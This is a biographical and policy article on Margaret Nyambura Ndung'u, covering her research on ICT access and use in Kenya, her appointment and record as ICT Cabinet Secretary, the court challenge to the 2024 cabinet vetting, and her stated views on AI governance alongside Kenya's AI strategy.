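# Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u: researcher, digital policy adviser and Kenya's ICT Cabinet Secretary, 2024 to 2025

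## Education, research and policy work before 2024

Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u is a Kenyan information systems researcher and digital policy adviser. She headed the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy (the ICT ministry) from August 2024 to January 2025 as Cabinet Secretary, Kenya's term for a minister. The president nominates each Cabinet Secretary and the National Assembly votes on the choice; Mzalendo's text of the approval motion (2024) cites Article 152(2) of the constitution as the basis for the vote. The constitution also bars Cabinet Secretaries from sitting in parliament, so the posts can go to people from outside politics. The ministry deals with information and communications technology, that is, telephones, the internet, computers and the services that run on them. According to its *Ministry Leadership* page, it has one state department for ICT and the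 digital economy and another for broadcasting and telecommunications, with directorates for ICT security, digital infrastructure, and the digital economy and emerging technologies.

The career in outline:

- 2011: PhD in Information Systems, University of Nairobi
- 2012: co-author of a review of Kenya's ICT sector for Research ICT Africa
- 2018 to 2021: member of the Communications and Multimedia Appeals Tribunal
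- August 2024 to January 2025: Cabinet Secretary for ICT, followed by William Kabogo
- After the cabinet post: declines a nomination as High Commissioner (ambassador within the Commonwealth) to Ghana
- 2025: role with a United Nations-backed advisory board on digital public infrastructure

### Education and academic posts

Ndung'u earned a BSc in Information Sciences at Moi University, then an MBA in Management Science and a doctorate at the University of Nairobi. GEDIA Network's short biography, *Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u*, dates the doctorate to 2011. Profiles differ on its subject. The University of Cape Town's *Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u* lists computer science, while GEDIA Network, the ICT ministry and Research ICT Africa list Information Systems. Her published work fits Information Systems, which is closer to management and social research than to programming.

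Ndung'u then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Tshwane University of Technology in Pretoria, where she supervised MBA students. *Dr. Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u*, her official biography from the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, also lists, without dates, a certificate in Media Studies and Information Management from Hamburg University and one in Internet Governance and Cybersecurity Diplomacy from the Diplo Foundation, which trains diplomats and officials in digital policy.

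Ndung'u lectured part-time at the University of Nairobi's computing school and founded a consultancy called INIIT Kenya. She also became lead Kenya partner of Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town-based research network that surveys how Africans use ICT and advises on policy. In that role, her job was to manage the network's research projects in Kenya. Most of the evidence about her thinking before 2024 comes from her involvement with the network.

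### The doctoral research

The Kenyan technology news site Techweez (2024) described the thesis as a study of how new technologies contribute to quality of life. Two journal articles from the same years give a fuller idea of the work, and both draw on the capability approach of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen.

Sen held that development should be judged by what people are able to do and be, not by income or goods alone. He called the things a person does or is "functionings", such as eating well, keeping in touch with relatives or running a shop. A person's capability is the range of functionings open to them. How much a good widens that range depends on what Sen's followers call conversion factors, such as skills, health, social custom, electricity supply and the law. If two neighbours own the same phone but only one can read easily and pay for airtime, the phone gives them different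 capabilities, though a survey that counts phones would record their households as equal.

Ndung'u regularly wrote with Timothy Waema, a professor of information systems at the University of Nairobi. Their 2011 paper, *Development outcomes of internet and mobile phones use in Kenya*, used two household surveys to examine whether wide use of phones and the internet expanded or reduced households' social, economic and knowledge capabilities. Households valued the technologies highly, especially mobile phones, but some capabilities grew while others suffered, and low-income households reported both good and bad outcomes. Mobile phone use had spread across the country, while internet use was still limited and confined to towns. Ndung'u and Waema expected mobile internet to narrow this gap.

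They concluded that a person's social, economic and knowledge status, together with their choices, determines how the technology affects them. The evidence is households' own perceptions. This suits a theory concerned with the lives people value, but it supports a causal claim less well, because a family's account of how a phone changed its income does not measure the actual effect.

In the second article, *Factors influencing usage of new technologies in low-income households in Kenya*, Ndung'u, Waema and Mitullah (2012) argued that access to e-mail, the internet and mobile phones does not automatically lead to their use, and that a combination of individual, social, economic, environmental, cultural and knowledge factors determines whether and how people use them. The data came from a 2010 survey that collected qualitative and quantitative data from 40 households in three Nairobi clusters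 (Ofafa 1, Umoja II and Riruta Satellite), which had been part of Research ICT Africa's 2007 survey.

Age, income, gender, education, skills and marital status all influenced use. Men used the technologies more than women did and had also spent more years at school. Ndung'u and her colleagues suggested that schooling might explain the difference, and inferred that equal educational opportunity would close it. But they also found that confident users of M-Pesa, the mobile money service that Safaricom launched in 2007, came from every level of education. At least in these households, limited schooling evidently did not keep people from using a service they found useful enough, so the gender difference may have had other causes too.

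Forty households are too few to give a reliable percentage for Nairobi, let alone Kenya. If they had been a simple random sample, a finding that half of them used e-mail would have had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and picking them from only three neighbourhoods probably makes the estimate less reliable. Once the researchers divide the households by age, income and education, each group has only a handful, too few to tell whether education matters in itself or only because more educated people also earn more.

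The central argument, that access does not automatically lead to use, needs much less evidence. Finding people who have access but do not use it is enough, and a small study with qualitative data is a reasonable way to find them and learn why. A larger survey would be needed to measure how common they are.

### The 2012 sector review

That larger survey is part of *Understanding what is happening in ICT in Kenya* (Waema and Ndung'u, 2012), a review of the whole sector and one of twelve national reviews by Research ICT Africa. The review combined statistics from the regulator, then called the Communications Commission of Kenya, with surveys targeting 1,200 households and 500 informal businesses. Christoph Stork led the survey work across the participating countries, and Waema led the Kenyan study.

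Mobile phones had overtaken fixed lines and payphones. Kenya had 29.2 million mobile subscriptions in June 2012, equal to 74% of the population, although a person with two SIM cards counts twice. Fixed lines had fallen from 696,501 in 2008–09 to 379,301 two years later. Only 5.4% of respondents had used a public payphone in the previous three months.

Internet use was harder to count. The regulator estimated that there were 11.8 million users in March 2012, about 30% of a population of 39.5 million. It based this on subscriptions rather than a survey, counting one user for each mobile data subscription, ten for each fixed-wireless one, and a hundred for each fixed cable, fibre or satellite connection. The review's figures imply that about 51,000 connections in the last group accounted for more than 5.1 million of the users. If those connections actually averaged 50 users each, the national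 total would fall by more than a fifth.

The household survey asked people directly and found that 26.6% used the internet. That put Kenya third among the African countries surveyed, behind South Africa (33.7%) and Botswana (27%). The survey's figure is a share of respondents and the regulator's is a share of the whole population, so their closeness does little to confirm the regulator's method. Among those who went online, 77.8% used mobile phones and 72.4% used internet cafes, with many using both. The review also reports that 81.4% of Kenyan respondents had joined a social media platform, which can only be a share of internet users.

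Several results repeat, on a national scale, the point about access and use from the Nairobi study:

| What was available | What people made of it |
|---|---|
| Three new undersea cables, with a large rise in international bandwidth | Kenya used 3.1% of the capacity in March 2012; retail broadband prices had fallen little |
| Mobile networks covering most of the population | 68.2% of informal businesses used a mobile phone for work, but 3.4% used the internet |
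| A government target of 210 "digital villages", or local access centres | 37 existed |

Women owned 48.1% of the informal businesses in the survey, men owned 37.1%, and the rest were jointly owned. Of the businesses owned by men, 6.1% used the internet, compared with 1.8% of those owned by women. Ndung'u was leading a separate project on gender differences in this sector at the time.

Waema and Ndung'u criticised how the state ran the sector. The ministry, the regulator, an advisory secretariat, the Kenya ICT Board, an e-government directorate and a Treasury computing service shared responsibility but coordinated little. It was unclear, for example, whether the Board or the secretariat should write the policy on business process outsourcing, an industry in which the government hoped to create jobs.

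Waema and Ndung'u also described political pressure on the regulator. Smaller operators wanted a lower mobile termination rate, the fee one operator pays another for completing a call, and the regulator had planned to cut it. The president stalled the cut in 2011 after lobbying by Safaricom and Telkom Kenya. They wrote that such interference compromised the regulator's independence. In their conclusions, however, they called the regulator's caution appropriate, because a badly judged cut could have hurt the industry. The regulator lowered the rate from 2.21 to 1.44 shillings a minute in November 2012, after a study it had commissioned found that the cuts would do no harm.

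The review also included a survey in which industry figures, analysts, academics and others rated the regulator. Seventy of the 115 people approached completed the questionnaire. Between 41% and 47%, depending on the market, judged the regulator's control of anti-competitive practices ineffective or highly ineffective. The respondents were selected insiders, some with a financial stake, and Waema and Ndung'u present the results as perceptions.

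The recommendations follow from the diagnosis. Waema and Ndung'u wanted the government to:

- write a detailed plan for carrying out ICT policy, in line with the 2010 constitution and Vision 2030, the national development programme
- sort out the overlapping mandates of the state bodies
- set rules for sharing, auctioning and reusing radio spectrum, since lower frequencies reach further and would make rural mobile broadband cheaper
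- create a framework for managing publicly funded cables, and protect them from theft and vandalism
- deal with weak cybersecurity and the lack of a data protection policy
- take care with a waiver of import duty on foreign software, which could hurt Kenyan developers

Most of this was work for the ministry that Ndung'u would head twelve years later. The list is mainly about institutions and infrastructure. It includes little on the obstacles inside households, the subject of her doctoral research, beyond a call for public awareness of social media and a framework to protect users' rights.

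### Why people stayed offline

A 2017 study returned to those obstacles. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned it, with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre. *Internet Use Barriers and User Strategies* (Chair, 2017) compared the results from Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Rwanda. Research ICT Africa held the focus groups in November 2016. According to APC's *Access and beyond*, they brought together internet users, new users and non-users from urban and rural areas, and focused on what people did with and without subsidised data.

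Ndung'u summarised the Kenyan discussions in *Research ICT Africa Beyond Access Study*. Cost came up most often. Most participants who used the internet knew how to do what they wanted online but could not afford data bundles or a suitable device. Those who rarely went online often had a basic feature phone and wanted a smartphone. Some participants saved money by connecting through a friend's phone without the friend's knowledge, choosing buses with free Wi-Fi, visiting people who had a connection at home, or working late into the night before a bonus bundle expired.

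Other barriers had little to do with price. Coverage was poor in rural areas, and one man who spent 2015 in a town in Kitui county had to go online with a feature phone, which worked on a lower frequency, instead of his smartphone. Lack of skills was a serious problem in the countryside, though not the main one for people already online. Participants also worried that thieves would watch free Wi-Fi spots, because anyone sitting there would have a phone worth stealing. In Kibra, a low-income settlement in Nairobi, people usually carried cheap phones and decided each morning whether the day's errands justified taking a better one.

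That last detail illustrates why Ndung'u kept separating access from use. A Kibra resident with a smartphone at home and free Wi-Fi down the road has access by any ordinary count, but may still spend the day offline. Parents approved of the government's plan to give laptops to primary schools but wanted controls on content, and said that parents needed to understand the internet before they could guide their children.

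Focus groups are good at bringing out reasons like these, but they don't show how many people share them. The findings are also too old to describe Kenya today. The doctoral surveys and the sector review cover Kenya from 2007 to 2012, when a quarter of survey respondents were online, and the focus groups date from late 2016. Ndung'u later co-wrote reports on newer, nationally representative surveys. *The State of ICT in Kenya* (Ndung'u, Lewis and Mothobi) used the 2017 round, and *After Access 2022-2023, Digital Africa Post the Pandemic* (Ndung'u, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used the round after the Covid-19 pandemic.

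### Policy work

Ndung'u's policy work is less well documented than her research, and much of the record comes from Ndung'u herself. In an interview reported in The Star's *It was like a dream! Says ICT CS nominee Margaret Ndung'u* (2024) after her cabinet nomination, she said she had worked in ICT and development for about twenty years, much of that time in health. She said this work included helping to set up the first telemedicine project at Amref, a Nairobi-based African health charity. The interview is the only source for this role, and it does not give the project's date or location.

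In the same interview, Ndung'u said she had supported the development of Kenya's ICT strategy and added, "2014-2018, I was the secretary to the taskforce." The ministry's biography supports the general claim, listing the Kenya National ICT Master Plan among the policies she worked on while seconded to public bodies. The years are doubtful, because Waema and Ndung'u noted in their 2012 review that the ministry already seemed to be finalising a master plan, so a taskforce that drafted it would have done much of its work before 2014. "2014-2018" may be the period the plan covered rather than the years she was secretary.

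The biography also credits Ndung'u with work on the Kenya National Digital Masterplan 2022–2032, a plan of the government's ICT Authority. It says she assisted with developing and implementing these strategies but does not identify any chapter or programme as hers, so neither plan should be treated as a statement of her views.

At the African Union, Ndung'u worked on internet governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions by which governments, companies and civil society run the internet. The ministry lists two documents she contributed to while on secondment to the African Union Commission: a Continental Internet Governance Strategy for 2019–2023 and a Child Online Safety and Empowerment Policy dated 2024. The policy addresses a concern that Kenyan parents had raised in the 2016 focus groups.

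Ndung'u told the interviewer that she had also run training in internet governance across all the member states. She said she ran the youth training for the 2022 Internet Governance Forum in Ethiopia and helped organise the 2023 forum in Japan. The forum is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. Her own account is the only source for these training and organising roles, while the official biography is the source for her part in the two African Union documents.

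Independent sources record Ndung'u's appointment to the Communications and Multimedia Appeals Tribunal, which hears complaints against journalists, media companies and telecommunications providers, and appeals against the communications regulator and the Media Council of Kenya. Business Daily's *Mucheru names start-up founder, data scientist to media tribunal* reported that Joe Mucheru, then Cabinet Secretary for ICT, had appointed her and Mbesa Malombe, a start-up founder, for three years from 15 August. Both took the oath on 20 September, according to the Judiciary of Kenya's *Communications & Multimedia Appeals Tribunal members take Oath* (2018).

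The appointment put Ndung'u, who had co-written criticism of the regulator, on the panel that could overturn the regulator's decisions. The panel could also impose heavy fines on journalists and media houses, and Business Daily reported fears that the government would use it to punish critical coverage under the pretext of enforcing professional standards.

Law reports suggest that the term ended between August and October 2021. Kenya Law's *Communication and Multimedia Appeals Tribunal* (2021) lists both Ndung'u and Malombe among the officers for August 2021, when the tribunal issued a procedural ruling in a subscriber's complaint against the mobile operator Airtel. Neither is on the October list from Kenya Law (2021), which is consistent with a three-year term ending in mid-August. Ndung'u was not among the seven members the ministry named in March 2024 (The Star, 2024).

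Ndung'u later became interested in cybersecurity. The ministry and the Global Network Initiative's *Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u* both describe Ndung'u as a founding member of the Network of African Women in Cybersecurity, and the ministry also lists Ndung'u as a member of the African Union's cybersecurity expert group. Both sources also list Ndung'u as a member of the Internet Governance Forum's policy network on meaningful access, which is concerned with whether people who have a connection can afford it, trust it and do anything useful with it. Organisations usually compile biographical notes like these from information the person supplies, so the agreement between them is weak corroboration.

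## Nomination, approval and work as Cabinet Secretary

### Why the post was vacant

Ndung'u's predecessor lost the ICT ministry in a political crisis that began with a tax bill. The Finance Bill 2024 would have introduced or raised taxes on goods and services including cancer treatment, sanitary pads and diapers, according to JURIST's *Kenya Human Rights Commission files petition to revoke appointment of cabinet secretaries*. Young Kenyans led nationwide protests against the bill, starting on 18 June. Protesters stormed parliament in late June, and on 26 June President William Ruto declined to sign the bill and recommended that parliament withdraw it. These dates come from the High Court of Kenya's *Constitutional Petition No. E015 of 2024* (2026), a judgment on the cabinet changes that followed.

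The crisis also touched the ministry directly. Internet connections failed in Kenya a few hours after protesters entered parliament, as Mwanaspoti's *Full in tray* recalled in a preview of the new minister's workload. The government denied causing the outage. Edward Kisiang'ani, the Principal Secretary for broadcasting and telecommunications, blamed unnamed "saboteurs". (A Principal Secretary is the official who runs a state department under the Cabinet Secretary.)

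On 11 July Ruto dismissed the Attorney-General and every Cabinet Secretary except Musalia Mudavadi, who was Prime Cabinet Secretary and head of foreign affairs. In *Changes in the National Government Executive*, Ruto (2024) said he had listened to the public and appraised the cabinet's performance as a whole. He promised a "broad-based government" drawn from different sectors and political groups, and left the Principal Secretaries in charge of the ministries in the meantime.

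Ruto dismissed Eliud Owalo, the Cabinet Secretary for ICT, along with other members of the cabinet. He gave no reasons for individual dismissals, and he listed some of the ministry's work among the government's successes: 17,000 government services online and 274 digital hubs in operation. He soon nominated ten of the dismissed members again, but not Owalo.

### The nomination

Ndung'u said in an interview quoted by The Star that she was working at home when a member of parliament phoned to ask for an updated CV. She said she sent it and forgot about it, but the MP called again to say that the governor would be in touch. The governor then told her that the President wanted to speak to her. Ndung'u guessed that her training work and her part in Kenya's ICT strategy had counted in her favour. The article names neither the MP nor the governor, so it is unclear why they put her forward.

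Ndung'u was little known outside her field. Mwanaspoti described her public profile as scarce but reported that the CV circulating online had largely inspired confidence within the industry. State House's summary of her career credited her with a key role in the African Union's data policy framework and said she had coordinated an online course in internet governance used by 30 national and regional schools.

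Ruto nominated Ndung'u on 19 July 2024, according to his official statement, *On the Constitution of the National Government Cabinet* (Ruto, 2024). She was one of 11 nominees, ten for Cabinet Secretary and one for Attorney-General. Five of the ten had sat in the dismissed cabinet, and State House named Ndung'u among the five newcomers. Techweez also listed her in this first group, but The Star placed her in a second group that Ruto announced on 24 July.

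### Hearing, vote and swearing-in

Ruto sent the names to the Speaker of the National Assembly, who passed them to the Committee on Appointments. On 25 July the Assembly invited the public to comment on the nominees.

Ndung'u set out her plans in a video interview before her hearing, reported in The Star's *Cheap internet, cyber security top my priorities* (2024). Her first priority was to make internet services available and affordable in towns and rural areas across the country. She also wanted to narrow the gap between men's and women's use of technology, which her own research had measured, and to protect children online. Her other priorities were cybersecurity, data protection and ethical behaviour online, but she gave no targets or dates for any of her plans.

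The committee held its hearings between 1 and 5 August and broadcast them live. It heard Ndung'u on 2 August. Each nominee completed a handwritten questionnaire on their education, work experience and net worth. The committee also sought references from six public bodies: the anti-corruption commission, the criminal investigators, the tax authority, the student loans board, the registrar of political parties and the commission that recognises university degrees.

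The committee found Ndung'u and 18 others suitable. The majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, presented the findings to the House on 7 August, as recorded in the Parliament of Kenya's *National Assembly Hansard* (2024). He said the committee had weighed the background, qualifications, experience, integrity and hearing performance of all 19 nominees, but he did not discuss Ndung'u individually.

The committee rejected only one nominee, Stella Soi Lang'at, a career civil servant nominated for gender and culture. It turned her down because she had not shown adequate knowledge of the ministry's subject, and it also held her frequent changes of job against her. The first objection was less likely to apply to Ndung'u, who had worked on ICT and development for about twenty years.

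The House approved the 19 nominees and rejected Lang'at. Ruto formally appointed the 19 the same day, and they took the oath at State House on Thursday 8 August.

Ndung'u arrived at the ministry's headquarters the next day and met department heads and the chief executives of its state corporations. The two Principal Secretaries, Kisiang'ani and John Tanui, who ran the departments day to day and had stayed in their posts, received her. Nairobi Business Monthly's *ICT CS Ndung'u assures inclusive, open and safe digital space* (2024) reported her saying that she knew some of the ministry's challenges from earlier work on a master plan and policy.

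### Objections and the court case

The public sent the committee 837 memoranda about the nominees. The committee accepted only 181, because the law on parliamentary approval requires anyone contesting a nominee to submit a written statement on oath. The other 656, or 78%, were unsworn. Ichung'wah pointed out that some of these supported the nominees.

*MPs rubber-stamp Ruto picks, reject Soi* (Thiong'o, 2024) presents the Assembly as a "conveyor belt for the Executive". It also quotes an MP, Suzanne Ndunge, who asked how ministers dismissed for lack of competence could have acquired it within a month. Her criticism applied to the returning ministers, not to Ndung'u, who had never been in the cabinet. Most of the sworn objections also concerned the returning ministers, with 163 affidavits arguing that ten nominees could not lawfully return after their dismissal.

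Ichung'wah's remaining grounds were corruption and abuse of power, integrity, the nomination of people from the minority party, gender balance, and the absence of special interest groups. He tied none of them to Ndung'u. The debate over individual integrity centred on better-known politicians such as Wycliffe Oparanya and Hassan Joho.

On the day of the swearing-in, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, a non-governmental organisation, and the activist Wanjiru Gikonyo asked the High Court to annul all 19 appointments. They made four main complaints:

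- The committee had not told the public in advance what criteria it would use.
- It had rejected unsworn memoranda without giving the senders a chance to correct them.
- The ministers took office less than a day after the vote, leaving the public little time to read the committee's report.
- Parliament had approved Oparanya despite concerns from the anti-corruption commission.

*Why KHRC, Gikonyo Seek to Nullify Ruto's Cabinet Appointments* (Cornel), KHRC's own account of the case, singles out only one nominee, Oparanya. None of the arguments concerned Ndung'u's record or qualifications, but she would have lost her post along with the other appointees if the petition had succeeded.

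The committee defended itself the following week, saying its members had scrutinised every submission, as Vidija (2024) reported in *Committee on Appointments says petitions against CS nominees thoroughly reviewed*. Junet Mohamed, a committee member, added that they had turned unsworn memoranda into questions for the nominees. This practice would be a good answer to the complaint about procedure, since the substance of an objection could still reach the hearing. But Mohamed's remark is weak evidence of what happened in Ndung'u's round, because he was presenting two later nominees. They had drawn only four memoranda between them, three of them unsworn, which are far easier to turn into questions than the 656 submissions in her round.

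The High Court joined this petition to three others and ruled on 30 June 2026, after Ndung'u had left office. She was an interested party, meaning the outcome could affect her. The court upheld the nominations, the vetting and the appointments. It found that the Assembly had given adequate notice and a reasonable chance to take part. It also accepted the oath requirement as a legitimate safeguard because the requirement makes people support their allegations with evidence. All three judges agreed on public participation, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *High Court Ruling*. Justice Jairus Ngaah dissented on the return of dismissed ministers and the appointment of opposition politicians, but neither point applied to Ndung'u.

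The petitioners did win on gender. The constitution allows no more than two-thirds of an appointed body to be of the same gender, and the judges counted seven women in a cabinet of 25. They gave the president 120 days to comply. The petitioners had counted seven women among 24 members in 2024, including Ndung'u. The ruling concerned the cabinet's overall composition and cast no doubt on her own appointment. Muthoni's *Blow to Ruto as court shuts window to save Cabinet* reports that the Court of Appeal later declined to suspend the order. The Attorney-General was still seeking a suspension in late November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

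Katiba Institute (2026), a constitutional litigation group and one of the successful petitioners, still objects to the way Parliament handles public comments. It argues that the oath requirement shuts out people who cannot read, do not know what an affidavit is, or cannot reach or afford a commissioner for oaths within a week. The court's reasoning explains why a serious accusation should be sworn. It is less persuasive when a member of the public only doubts that a nominee knows the subject, which was the committee's own reason for rejecting Lang'at.

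### The Digital Superhighway

The largest programme Ndung'u took over was the Digital Superhighway, the government's plan to lay 100,000 km of fibre-optic cable, open 25,000 public Wi-Fi hotspots and set up 1,450 digital hubs, local centres where people can get online and learn digital skills. The government wanted to finish the cable by the end of its term in August 2027.

According to figures Owalo gave as departing minister, which Mwanaspoti reported, the government had laid 10,219 km of cable, about 10% of the target, and opened 274 hubs, about 19%. It had also distributed 16,804 digital devices to hubs and educational institutions. The journalists could not independently verify the hubs. The share of hubs completed was almost the same as for the "digital villages" in the 2012 sector review, because the government had raised the target along with the number of centres.

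The cable target was harder still to meet. Owalo's figure is equivalent to roughly 430 km a month over two years. To lay the remaining 89,800 km by August 2027, the ministry would have needed about 2,500 km a month, nearly six times the earlier pace. Ndung'u was in office for about five months, long enough to lay a little over 2,000 km at the old pace, or 2% of the target. Even if she had doubled that pace at once, the programme would have been far behind schedule when she left.

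Business Daily had found outages at free Wi-Fi hotspots in Nairobi markets weeks after their launch. Owalo blamed market associations, which he said had failed to pay running costs such as electricity. The government had also promised locally assembled smartphones for $40, about 5,200 shillings, but an April 2024 study by two business organisations found them selling for as much as 10,559 shillings.

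Ndung'u would have known both problems from her research on access and use. A hotspot without power adds to the total but connects nobody, and a phone at twice the promised price is hardest to afford for the households the programme most needs to reach.

The ministry also had yet to turn the Postal Corporation into an e-commerce and logistics business or revive the state broadcaster, the Kenya Broadcasting Corporation.

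### The ICT Authority's plan

The ICT Authority, the state agency that carries out much of the ministry's digital work, launched its 2024–2027 strategic plan on 13 September, five weeks after Ndung'u took office. Kanali (2024), in *Kenya launches $2,4bn digital inequality strategy*, put the cost at $2.4 billion. The plan centred on the Digital Superhighway and covered digital literacy, secure broadband and online government services.

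At the launch, Ndung'u said that her ministry would lead the work. Her speech, reported in CIO Africa's *ICT Authority Launches Strategic Digital Plan*, repeated the existing targets for fibre, hotspots and hubs and linked the plan to the National Digital Masterplan of 2022. An agency is unlikely to write a multi-year plan in five weeks, so most of it was probably written before she took office. Her own emphasis was on using digital technology to empower women, especially in rural areas.

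The state had spent heavily on its national fibre network over the previous 10 to 15 years. The authority's chief executive, Stanley Kamanguya, wanted private companies to use the network and sell capacity on it to their own customers, which was the newer idea in the plan. The authority would put the revenue back into the plan and the government's wider digital programme.

This took up a problem from the 2012 review, in which Waema and Ndung'u asked for a framework to manage publicly funded cables. The plan could bring unused capacity into service and help pay for maintenance. Whether it would make the internet cheaper depends on the terms. If the authority charges companies a high price to raise revenue, they will pass the cost on to customers, and the plan will work against Ndung'u's first priority.

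### DigiKen

Ndung'u launched Digital Platforms Kenya, or DigiKen, on 7 October 2024. UNESCO, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), UN Women and the UN Capital Development Fund lead its implementation, and the UN's Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund shares the cost. UNEP's *Kenya unveils DigiKen, pioneers a sustainable, inclusive digital future* (2024) describes Ndung'u as spearheading the programme. However, she had been in office for only about two months, and an arrangement with so many partners usually takes longer to negotiate, so it is safer to credit her with launching DigiKen than with conceiving it.

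The programme concentrates on small businesses, particularly environmental ones led by women and young people. It offers them access to capital and ways to reduce investors' risk. By 2027 the partners aimed to:

- train more than 20,000 government officials in digital governance
- support 15 innovation hubs teaching digital skills, media literacy and artificial intelligence in underserved communities
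- create 4,500 direct and 20,000 indirect jobs
- improve access to digital platforms for more than two million people

They also planned a media literacy policy and a national AI strategy. The $55 million in UNEP's announcement is the private investment that the partners expected to attract, not the programme's budget.

### The record against the priorities

Set beside the list that Ndung'u gave before her hearing, the two launches cover some priorities much better than others:

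| Priority in July 2024 | Closest measure in the two launches |
|---|---|
| Access | Fibre, Wi-Fi and hub targets, all inherited |
| Affordability | No target for the price of data or devices |
| Gender gap | DigiKen support for businesses led by women; a stated aim of empowering rural women |
| Child safety online | Media literacy training and policy, not specifically for children |
| Cybersecurity | Secure broadband infrastructure |
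| Data protection | General recommendations for digital policy that respects rights |

DigiKen, a new programme, matched her priorities most closely on the gender gap. It had UN Women as a partner and offered money and investment support, which goes further than training alone. But it targeted business owners, while the Nairobi study had found differences between men and women in ordinary household use.

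Affordability is the more surprising gap, since Ndung'u had made it a top priority alongside access and knew from the 2016 focus groups how much cost mattered. More cable can lower prices if it increases competition or cuts operators' costs, but the undersea cables covered in her 2012 review had done little to lower retail prices.

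## The position on governing AI and Kenya's AI strategy

### The speech in New York

AI was not among the priorities Ndung'u listed before her parliamentary hearing, but less than seven weeks after taking office she spoke about it at an event beside the 79th session of the UN General Assembly. This was very likely the event the US State Department held in New York on 23 September 2024. Githinji's *Kenya advancing policies for optimal deployment of artificial intelligence*, the Kenyan government's report of her speech, gives no date or host, but the session title it gives is almost identical to that of the American event. VOA, the US government broadcaster, also describes the American event as a side event of the General Assembly. The match is not certain, because the department's transcript, Blinken's *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development* (2024), does not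 name Ndung'u.

Her argument had four steps:

1. International debate about AI concentrates on the most advanced systems. It often takes a risk-based approach, in which rules become stricter as the possible harm grows.
2. Many developing countries are in a very different position, because "you cannot govern what you do not have, produce, or fully understand."
3. Governments should therefore widen access to AI while they reduce its risks, without making either one wait for the other.
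4. Rules should limit the risks without burdening private companies with compliance costs they cannot bear.

Ndung'u wanted countries to help each other by training people, sharing knowledge and technical expertise, and developing technology together. She praised the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and a US-led General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Kenya had backed that resolution before she joined the cabinet, as the EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) records.

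Much of this suited the event, where Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, announced a partnership with eight technology companies to give poorer countries more computing power, training and local data. But Blinken called governance the foundation for making AI more inclusive, while Ndung'u argued that a country without access has little to build governance on.

She also said that Kenya had developed guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks of AI, especially in cybersecurity and national infrastructure. Githinji does not name the guidelines, and it is unclear which ones Ndung'u meant, but they probably did not cover AI in general. Four months later, in the draft *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025* (2025), the ministry called Kenya's existing legal and regulatory frameworks for AI inadequate and listed safety standards among the things the country still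 had to develop.

There is little evidence of Ndung'u's own views on AI, and most of it comes from this speech. Githinji quotes only two passages of the speech directly, and a minister speaking abroad usually presents the government's position. Ndung'u's earlier research on access and use was about phones and the internet, not AI.

### Governing systems made elsewhere

The line about what a country cannot govern does not distinguish between having a technology, producing it and understanding it. Kenya produces few advanced AI systems but uses many. According to the ministry's draft, Kenyan banks and telecommunications companies already used AI to detect fraud. At the New York event, David Zapolsky of Amazon described a text-message service in Kenya run by Jacaranda Health, a non-profit. The service uses AI to answer mothers' questions and refer them for care if it detects a risk, and it had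 reached 1.5 million mothers. If the service misread a message about bleeding, the harm would happen in Kenya, wherever the underlying model came from.

Producing a technology is not a condition for governing it either. Countries routinely regulate medicines that they import.

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates the risks of a model's capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, from the risks of deploying it in a particular place. Deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers and a welfare system that offers no appeal. Orembo also cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model can pass every test of dangerous capabilities and still cause harm like this, because the tests seldom cover the languages and institutions involved.

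Orembo works for Research ICT Africa, the network whose Kenyan projects Ndung'u once managed, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. The article is an opinion piece, and its examples show that such harms are possible, but not how common they are. Still, the possibility of such severe harm is enough to show that an importing country needs rules.

Orembo agrees with Ndung'u that global debate pays too much attention to the most advanced systems, but draws a different lesson, that countries importing AI need their own evidence about its safety because otherwise they depend on tests done elsewhere. The strongest part of Ndung'u's line is therefore the part about understanding, since a regulator who cannot examine a system has to rely on what the seller or another government says about it.

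The shared expertise she called for would help with this, since Kenyan officials could learn to design tests and interpret the results. But testers would also need suitable access to the model, computing power to run it, and freedom to choose what to test and publish what they find. Githinji's report mentions wider access to AI technologies but none of these conditions for testing them.

The worry about compliance costs also applies less to large companies. A multinational selling the same medical chatbot in 30 countries could spread the cost of a safety audit that a small Nairobi company could struggle to pay for. A risk-based approach can allow for this by requiring the most evidence where mistakes would do the most damage, so it may suit Kenya better than the speech implied.

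### The national AI strategy

The ministry was already working on a national AI strategy when Ndung'u took office, or began within days. On 16 August 2024, eight days after she was sworn in, the ICT board of the Kenya Private Sector Alliance (KEPSA) met to collect companies' views on the strategy. KEPSA described the meeting as part of "ongoing engagements" led by the ministry and the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, which had the task of developing the strategy. KEPSA's account does not mention Ndung'u.

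The draft describes how the work proceeded but gives no dates. Participants in three large workshops set the direction and elected a smaller working group, which met six more times. Researchers also interviewed officials and development partners, held focus groups and town hall meetings, and ran an online survey. Participants checked the result at two final workshops, one for the public sector and one for people working in AI. Germany, the European Union, Canada and Britain supported the process.

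The ministry released the draft for public comment in January 2025, the month William Kabogo replaced Ndung'u. On 17 January, KICTANet, a Kenyan ICT policy network, issued a call to its members titled *Contribute to the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025*. Kabogo launched the final version of the strategy in Nairobi on 27 March. Kimani (2025), in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*, reported that the strategy would cost at least 152 billion shillings by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure.

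The strategy aims to make Kenya Africa's leading centre for developing AI models. Its three pillars are infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, supported by governance, skills, investment and ethics. One reason the draft gives for developing AI locally is protection from the negative effects of systems built abroad, which may not fit Kenya's needs and values. This is closer to Orembo's concern than anything in the reported speech.

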